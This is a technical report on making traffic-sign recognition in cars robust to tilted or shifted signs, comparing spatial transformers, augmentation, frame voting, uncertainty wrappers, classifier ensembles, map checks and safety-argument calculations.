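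The equivariant transformer predicts the pose in coordinates where a rotation becomes a shift, which convolution can handle. Kaba and colleagues point out that this construction is not exact when the transformations have more dimensions than the image. A rotation combined with a horizontal and a vertical shift has three dimensions, one more than the image. This may explain the transformer's 13.2%, which otherwise looks surprising. Within the tested range, the group-equivariant network's guarantee covers only a rotation of zero.

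The consistency penalty improved robustness more than any of the specialized network designs, and it did not reduce accuracy on unaltered digits. Training on the worst of ten random transformations instead of a single one raised worst-case accuracy to 92.7%. Yang and colleagues chose λ by its worst-case accuracy on the test images, so these results are slightly inflated, but the penalty helped over a wide range of λ. The comparison controls only for augmentation, because the networks also differ in design and probably in size.

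### A flawed comparison on traffic signs

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019) seem to have made the only direct comparison between a spatial transformer and equivariant networks on traffic signs, in *Towards Learning Affine-Invariant Representations via Data-Efficient CNNs*. They trained ten networks of similar complexity on GTSRB without data augmentation. The spatial transformer scored 40.87%, a plain ResNet 88.35%, a group-equivariant network 91.47% and their own network 98.87%.

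These scores cannot be used to rank the methods. Eight of the ten networks scored below the organisers' simple 2011 baseline of 95.68%, while Arcos-García and colleagues got more than 99% with a single spatial transformer at the input. The spatial transformer in the comparison reached 98.24% on slightly distorted digits, so its training on signs probably failed.

In an experiment with their own network, Xu and colleagues added a penalty that pulls the eight outer weights of each 3-by-3 filter towards a common value, which makes the filter nearly the same at every angle. The penalty made almost no difference when the network was trained on all the images. With ten images per class, it raised accuracy by 1.5 percentage points on average across signs and two sets of digits. In that setting, augmentation improved accuracy on the signs more than the penalty did, from 84.15% to 87.84%.

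In *Revisiting Data Augmentation for Rotational Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), an alignment method related to the spatial transformer did better than augmentation on digits and pictures of toys only with fewer than 10,000 training images. GTSRB has 39,209 training images, but they show only 1,307 physical signs, so built-in invariance might still help for rare classes.

### What sign recognition uses in 2025 and 2026

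Most current systems have no separate step for straightening the sign. In their survey of road perception, Zhao and colleagues describe convolutional networks and vision transformers trained on labelled signs as the standard for classification. They also see a shift from choosing among fixed classes towards vision-language models, which connect images with text and can interpret the rule on a sign.

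Other systems locate and classify signs with one network. *Traffic Sign Recognition for Autonomous Driving Using Branched YOLOv2 and Geometric Features* (2026) uses the detector YOLOv2 for both tasks, then compares the outline inside each bounding box with a template for the predicted class. This check could catch a triangular sign that the network misclassified as circular, but a tilted triangle would match its own template less well unless the software also rotated the template.

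A network that detects and classifies signs in a single pass has no crop for a spatial transformer to correct. *CBAM-STN-TPS-YOLO* (2025), a system for detecting plants, puts the transformer in front of the detector, so it warps the whole picture. A single affine transformation of a road scene could not straighten two signs that lean in opposite directions. This system's thin-plate spline is more flexible, but there is no evidence yet that it works for signs.

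Large vision-language models are too slow for many cars, so researchers use them to train small networks. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026) had one model describe each type of sign in a sentence, such as "Red sign with white bar; no entry". A text encoder turned the sentences into vectors, and training pulled each picture's features towards the vector for its class. Only the small network has to run in the car. On GTSRB, the method raised a small convolutional network's accuracy under artificial shadows from 61.4% to 73.9%.

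Rotation was not tested, but one of the defences compared gives an indirect measure of tolerance to scale and shift, because it randomly resizes each test picture and pads it back to its original size. The table shows the effect of this defence on unattacked pictures, in per cent, for networks trained without the text descriptions.

| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Resized and padded |
|---|---|---|
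| ResNet-18 (convolutional) | 96.0 | 74.0 |
| ResNet-34 (convolutional) | 96.1 | 73.4 |
| Swin-T (vision transformer) | 99.5 | 95.3 |
| ViT-B/16 (vision transformer) | 99.0 | 96.0 |

The vision transformers performed much better, although ViT-B/16 divides the picture into fixed patches of 16 by 16 pixels and so has less built-in equivariance to small shifts than a convolutional network. Its tolerance presumably comes from its training and from being a much larger model. The test also does not separate the effects of size, position and the added border.

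With the text descriptions, all four networks reached 99.99% accuracy, or about one error in 10,000 pictures. The best entry on the GTSRB leaderboard makes about 29 errors in 10,000. This gap may mean that some physical signs appeared in both the training and test pictures, so the absolute scores should be read with caution.

### Whether explicit alignment still helps

No published experiment seems to compare a current sign classifier with and without a spatial transformer on rotated signs. Schmidt and colleagues built their module into a vision transformer, which to their knowledge nobody had done before, but they tested it on moth and medical images, not signs.

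The best evidence on traffic signs still comes from Lin and Lucey's 2016 experiment, in which a spatial transformer helped a very small network even though the plain network had also trained on distorted signs. The house-number test showed no such benefit. The difference is most likely due to the classifier's capacity, since a tiny network benefits when another module removes the distortion, while a larger one can learn to read tilted digits directly.

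For a sign classifier of ordinary size, training on rotated and shifted images with a consistency penalty is a better first choice than a spatial transformer. It adds no computation in the car, and the engineer can match the range of rotations to the tilts expected on the road. A spatial transformer is worth testing when the classifier has to be very small or the detector's bounding boxes are poor, but the plain network it is compared with should be trained with the same augmentation.

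## From one classified image to the vehicle's decision

Better training or a spatial transformer makes the classifier less likely to misread a given crop. But a car has many crops of each sign and usually a map as well, so one misread crop need not lead to a wrong speed limit. How well the other crops and the map protect the car depends mainly on whether they also fail when one crop is misread.

### Voting over the views of one sign

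The 80 km/h sign in the earlier example appears in about 65 frames as the car drives from 40 m to 10 m away. To save computing time, Mishra and colleagues' system runs its detector and classifier only on every third frame, which leaves about 22 readings. It then votes over the latest five readings.

If one class wins with enough votes and a high enough average softmax score, the system locks it in. Another class can replace it only by winning a later vote with a clearly higher average score. This keeps the display from flickering between 30 and 80. On the Indian test videos, accuracy was 64.75% without this memory and 75.33% with it.

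In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) found that commercial systems commonly remember a sign and its position until the car has passed it, however long that takes.

Suppose that a car takes a vote over 25 views, and that the classifier misreads each view with a probability of 5%, independently of the others. The vote can go wrong only if at least 13 views are wrong:

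$$P=\sum_{k=13}^{25}\binom{25}{k}\,0.05^{k}\,0.95^{25-k}\approx3.6\cdot10^{-11}$$

That is about one sign in 28 billion. With only five views, it is about one in 860.

This calculation fails if a sign is bent or the camera is tilted, because the tilt, and any error it causes, recurs in every view. A camera mounted crookedly after a windscreen repair tilts every sign on the road. Suppose that the classifier misreads 4% of signs in every view and each of the others in about 1% of views. The average error per view is still about 5%, but the vote is wrong for 4% of signs, about a billion times as often as in the earlier calculation.

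Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) measured how much voting helps on GTSRB's tracks in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*. They added rain, darkness, haze, dirt, a steamed-up lens and other disturbances to the images in software. Most disturbances stayed constant throughout a track, as they would on the road. A network loosely based on that of Arcos-García and colleagues then classified ten successive images of each sign.

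The network misread 7.89% of the individual images. Voting over the images seen so far lowered the error to 5.57% on average, and to 3.69% by the tenth image. If the errors had been independent, a vote over ten images would have been wrong less than 0.1% of the time. The disturbances did not include tilt or badly placed boxes, so the effect of voting on errors from those causes remains unmeasured.

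A steady display can still show the wrong sign. Mishra and colleagues measure consistency as the share of successive frames in which the label stays the same, and they point out that a system that gave the same wrong label throughout would score 100%.

### An estimate of uncertainty for each reading

An uncertainty wrapper is a program that estimates how likely the classifier's current answer is to be wrong, without using the network's internals or softmax scores. According to *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022), the wrapper separates errors due to the model from those due to poor images or use outside the intended area. For a classifier trained on German signs, it can use GPS coordinates to check that the car is in Germany.

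To judge image quality, the wrapper uses a decision tree, a series of simple questions that sorts images into groups. It might ask whether it is raining and then how dirty the lens is. For each group, the developers count the classifier's errors on images they have set aside, then calculate an upper limit u on the error rate. Groß and colleagues used a confidence level of 99.9%. If a group contains n independent images and the classifier made no errors on them, the limit follows from

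$$(1-u)^n=0.001$$

Their smallest permitted group had 200 images. Even without a single error, that supports a limit no lower than 3.4%.

They then extended the wrapper to use the history of readings. Its tree can also use the share of readings that agree with the vote, the number of readings, the number of different classes among them, and how certain the agreeing readings were. With this information, the wrapper guaranteed an uncertainty of 0.72% in 65.9% of cases. The original wrapper's lowest uncertainty was more than twice as high and applied to about half as many cases.

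Multiplying the uncertainties of the single readings gives a far lower combined uncertainty, but Groß and colleagues found this method highly overconfident. It again assumes that errors are independent. Ten readings with an uncertainty of 5% each would yield a combined uncertainty of one in ten trillion.

Even the 0.72% may be too low. The team calculated it from images in 392 tracks, using each track 28 times with different disturbances. Images of the same sign are not independent, and the team does not mention correcting for this.

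The wrapper could also miss an error caused by a leaning sign. If the classifier reads the 80 as a 30 in all ten views, the estimated uncertainty will tend to be low because the readings agree. The wrapper needs some measure of the sign's tilt to detect this risk.

### Voting among differently built networks

In N-version programming, an older software engineering method, several teams write the same program separately in the hope that they make different mistakes. Gao and colleagues applied it to sign classifiers. They trained three convolutional networks with different architectures, AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0, on the same GTSRB training images. They used half of the test images to set how much each network's vote counted and the other half to measure the results below.

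| Classifier | Accuracy (%) | Severe errors | Minor errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 94.17 | 45 | 155 |
| VGG16 | 97.37 | 20 | 62 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 98.13 | 17 | 27 |
| Majority vote | 97.88 | 17 | 56 |
| Weighted average of scores | 98.40 | 11 | 24 |

The majority vote was no better than EfficientNetB0 alone. If the networks' errors had been independent, at least two networks would have been wrong on about 0.3% of the images. The vote was wrong on 2.1%, so the networks must often have misclassified the same images.

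The weighted average worked better. It averages the softmax scores for each class c, as IDSIA's committee did, but gives each network its own weight:

$$\bar p_c=\sum_{i=1}^{3}w_i\,p_c^{(i)}$$

where each weight w is inversely proportional to the network's severity-weighted error. The weights were 0.126 for AlexNet, 0.301 for VGG16 and 0.573 for EfficientNetB0. Suppose that the networks give "80" scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, with the rest going to "30". The average for "80" is then 0.58, so the two weaker networks together overrule the strongest one.

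If the networks cast weighted votes for a class instead of contributing scores, the result always matches EfficientNetB0's prediction, because that network has more than half of the total weight. On a second split of the test images, weighted voting gave the same results as EfficientNetB0 alone.

Gao and colleagues also tested pixel changes chosen to cause errors. Under the stronger of their two attack methods, at its lower setting, the single networks were 47% to 57% accurate and the weighted average was 62% accurate. The weighted average made 48 severe errors, compared with 118 for the best single network, so it limited severe errors better than it preserved accuracy.

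The tests did not include tilted signs. Three networks trained on the same mostly upright signs would probably fail on many of the same tilted ones. More varied training might help more than different architectures, for instance if only one network trained on strongly rotated signs. Giving only one network a spatial transformer might also help.

### Maps and limits that do not exist

A map can catch an error that recurs in every view and every network, because a bent post does not change the speed limit stored in the map. *Joint interpretation of on-board vision and static GPS cartography* (2010) proposes rules for combining camera and map data. If the limit in use is too old, the car adopts the map's limit, unless a road with a different limit is so close that the car might be on either one.

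The map and camera can both give the same wrong speed limit. *Joint interpretation* describes such a case, in which the system still reached the correct limit of 50 km/h using rules that also take account of exit-lane plates and lane changes.

Thatcham recommends a simpler check, which is to reject any speed limit that does not exist in the country. This would catch a reading of 200 km/h in the Czech Republic, where Auto.cz says its staff have seen cars display that number. Accounting for the type of road would make the check stronger.

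But the list of permitted limits can be out of date. Colleagues of the Auto.cz reporter drove a new Fiat Panda and a new Audi Q7 on the Czech D3 motorway, where the limit is 150 km/h. Both cars ignored the signs because their data came from a time when the highest legal limit was 130 km/h.

Rules about a sign's position have the same weakness. Valeo's developers have their system read mainly the signs on the right, to avoid advertisements and signs that vandals have turned round. But the sign for the end of a town often stands on the left in Germany, so the rule makes that sign harder for the car to recognise.

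### The predicted angle as a warning signal

A spatial transformer at the input estimates the sign's tilt, which an uncertainty wrapper could use as a measure of image quality. If the transformation contains only a rotation, uniform scaling and a shift, then for tilts below 90 degrees

angle = arctan(θ₂₁ / θ₁₁)

The values 0.342 and 0.940 from the earlier example give a rotation of 20 degrees. If engineers have tested the classifier only up to 15 degrees, the car can treat this reading as uncertain. A large predicted shift would indicate a badly placed box.

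Comparing the estimated angles over time would reveal other problems. A leaning post should produce nearly the same angle throughout, so estimates of 3, 17 and −8 degrees in successive frames would suggest that the localisation network is failing. If every sign along the road seems to lean by 6 degrees, the camera is probably crooked.

Nobody seems to have tested the predicted angle or shift as a warning in a running system. Jaderberg and colleagues showed the predicted transformations for individual images, but only to illustrate what the module does. Schmidt and colleagues came closer with a module that predicts a distribution of transformations. A wide distribution could serve as a warning, but they use the distribution only to draw several transformations and average the resulting class predictions.

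A related method detects unfamiliar objects. In *Deep Anomaly Detection Using Geometric Transformations*, Golan and El-Yaniv (2018) trained a network to recognise which of several dozen transformations software had applied to an image. The network's scores form an unusual pattern when the object is unlike those in training. The method could help detect unknown sign types, but it does not measure how far a sign leans.

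The main weakness of using the predicted angle as a warning is that the localisation network can fail on the same signs as the classifier. The localisation network's predictions are least reliable at angles missing from its training data, so the car may receive no warning when a sign leans most.

False alarms are another problem. Suppose that 1% of signs lean by more than 15 degrees, and that the warning catches 90% of them but also flags 2% of the others. Of 10,000 signs, it would flag 90 that lean too far and 198 that do not, so more than two thirds of the warnings would be false. That rate is acceptable if the car only checks its map after each warning, but too high if it brakes. One could test the warning by rotating whole GTSRB tracks by known angles and counting the misread signs it catches and the false alarms it raises.

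### Errors unrelated to tilt or shift

Even a classifier that reads every sign correctly at every tilt can give the car the wrong speed limit, because the sign may apply to another lane. A 60 sign beside a motorway exit does not apply to a driver who stays on the motorway. Lazar and colleagues discard signs that are more than 100 m away, seen from behind, or too far from the drivable area. Another classifier then predicts whether a lane-specific limit applies to the car's path. *SignEye* (2024) treats the task as a multiple-choice question in which the software matches sign panels to lanes and roads.

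Supplementary plates change when or to whom a limit applies. *GeoDrive-Bench* (2026) notes that school speed limits in the United States hold only under posted conditions, such as stated times, flashing beacons or the presence of children. A car that reads only the number could slow down unnecessarily at midnight. To apply the sign correctly, it may need to read small text, check the time or detect children nearby.

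Unlike painted signs, LED signs often show bright digits on a dark background. Their lamps flicker too fast for people to notice, so a camera with a short exposure can capture part of a number while its lamps are off. Voting over frames may help because the missing part can change from one frame to the next.

If a lorry or a branch hides half the number on a speed-limit sign, a spatial transformer can only move the visible pixels. Lazar and colleagues therefore estimate how much of each sign is hidden, in steps of 25%, and whether it is readable. A system can also miss more signs than it misreads. The speed-limit reader in *Modular Traffic Sign Recognition applied to on-vehicle real-time visual detection* (2009) missed about 10% of signs and misclassified about 1%.

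A classifier with 43 classes must assign even an unknown sign to one of them, unless it has a way to decline. Mishra and colleagues' system has an "unknown" class. The system replaces that label more readily than the label of a real sign, so a few later readings can identify a sign that was too far away to recognize at first. The same rule could let the system settle on a wrong class for a sign that was missing from its training data.

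### Signs altered to deceive

People can also alter a sign so that a network misreads or overlooks it, even when the sign is upright and correctly framed in the crop. In a 2018 laboratory study, such alterations caused a research model to fail 63.5% of the time. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment and got 60.5%.

Cars on sale were much harder to deceive. In a paper presented at the 2025 Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS), Wang and colleagues tested whether published attacks could make four car models from leading brands in the United States overlook stop signs and 25 mph signs. The attacks worked in 2 of 30 combinations of sign, attack and car, a success rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original studies.

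They think the cars' memory for signs is a major reason. A car may remember a sign after detecting it once, so an attack that hides a sign has to keep working until the car passes. The same memory makes attacks with fake signs easier, because one false detection may be enough.

The result is reassuring only on average, since some attacks worked every time against a particular function of one car. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) had already reported consistent success against one commercial system. Wang and colleagues also looked at whether cars missed signs, so their tests do not show how often a car would read an altered 30 sign as an 80.

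Classifiers remain vulnerable without a car's other safeguards. MohajerAnsari and colleagues found that the accuracy of ordinary networks fell from 96% to 99% on GTSRB to 50% to 76% on deliberately altered signs. Their method of training with text descriptions recovered 1 to 12.5 percentage points.

### How robustness evidence enters a safety argument

The written safety argument that the ISO documents call for must connect test results to the car's behaviour. For a car that adopts speed limits automatically, the argument might begin with the claim that when the car passes a 20 km/h sign, the chance that it adopts a higher limit because of tilt or shift is below one in 1,000.

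The manufacturer then states an operating range, such as tilts up to 15 degrees and shifts up to 10% of the sign's width. Let q be the share of signs outside this range, and let e be the probability that the final vote over all views is too high. Let c be the share of such errors that the map or another check catches. The probability in the claim is then

$$P=(1-q)\,e_{\text{in}}\,(1-c_{\text{in}})+q\,e_{\text{out}}\,(1-c_{\text{out}})$$

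where "in" and "out" refer to signs inside and outside the range.

Suppose that e_in is 0.1%, that 1% of signs are outside the range, and that the map catches 90% of errors everywhere. Without evidence about signs outside the range, the cautious assumption is that the car misreads all of them, so e_out is 1. This gives

P = 0.99 · 0.001 · 0.1 + 0.01 · 1 · 0.1 ≈ 0.0011

and the claim fails by a small margin. Halving the error inside the range barely changes the result, which stays above 0.001. Extending the range so that only 0.5% of signs are outside it lowers P to 0.0006. In this example, a more accurate classifier matters less than a wider range or a better response to signs outside it.

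The manufacturer needs separate evidence for each number. For e_in, it can test many rotations and shifts or use certificates, which cover every angle in the range for a particular crop. Either way, it needs many different physical signs. If a classifier reads n independent signs without an error, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is about 3/n, so showing that e_in is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 signs. GTSRB's test set has 421, so even a perfect score would only give an upper limit of 0.7%. Only two of them are 20 km/h signs, and for that class the upper limit would be 78%.

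Surveyors have to estimate q on the roads where the car will drive. If they measure 5,000 randomly chosen signs and find 50 outside the range, q is between about 0.7% and 1.3%. They also need to record how badly the detector places its boxes, and repeat the survey as posts get hit and cameras shift.

The map may catch a smaller share c of the errors outside the range than of those inside it. Roadworks signs often stand on portable bases, so they probably lean more than permanent signs, and maps tend to lack them. If the map catches only half of the errors outside the range, P in the example rises to 0.005, five times the permitted value.

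The argument must also cover what the car does when it detects that it is outside the range. Groß and colleagues mention the simplex pattern, in which a monitor replaces a doubtful result with the output of a simpler, more reliable component. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (2022) is about such designs. A dashboard can leave the limit blank, and cruise control can keep its current speed and prompt the driver to confirm the new one. A driverless car could use the map's limit or, if the map has none, slow down gently to the lowest plausible limit.

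The car may need this response often. If it accepted only readings with the 0.72% uncertainty that Groß and colleagues could guarantee, it would reject about a third of the readings in their test. The manufacturer would have to show that the car is safe when it drives without the rejected readings.
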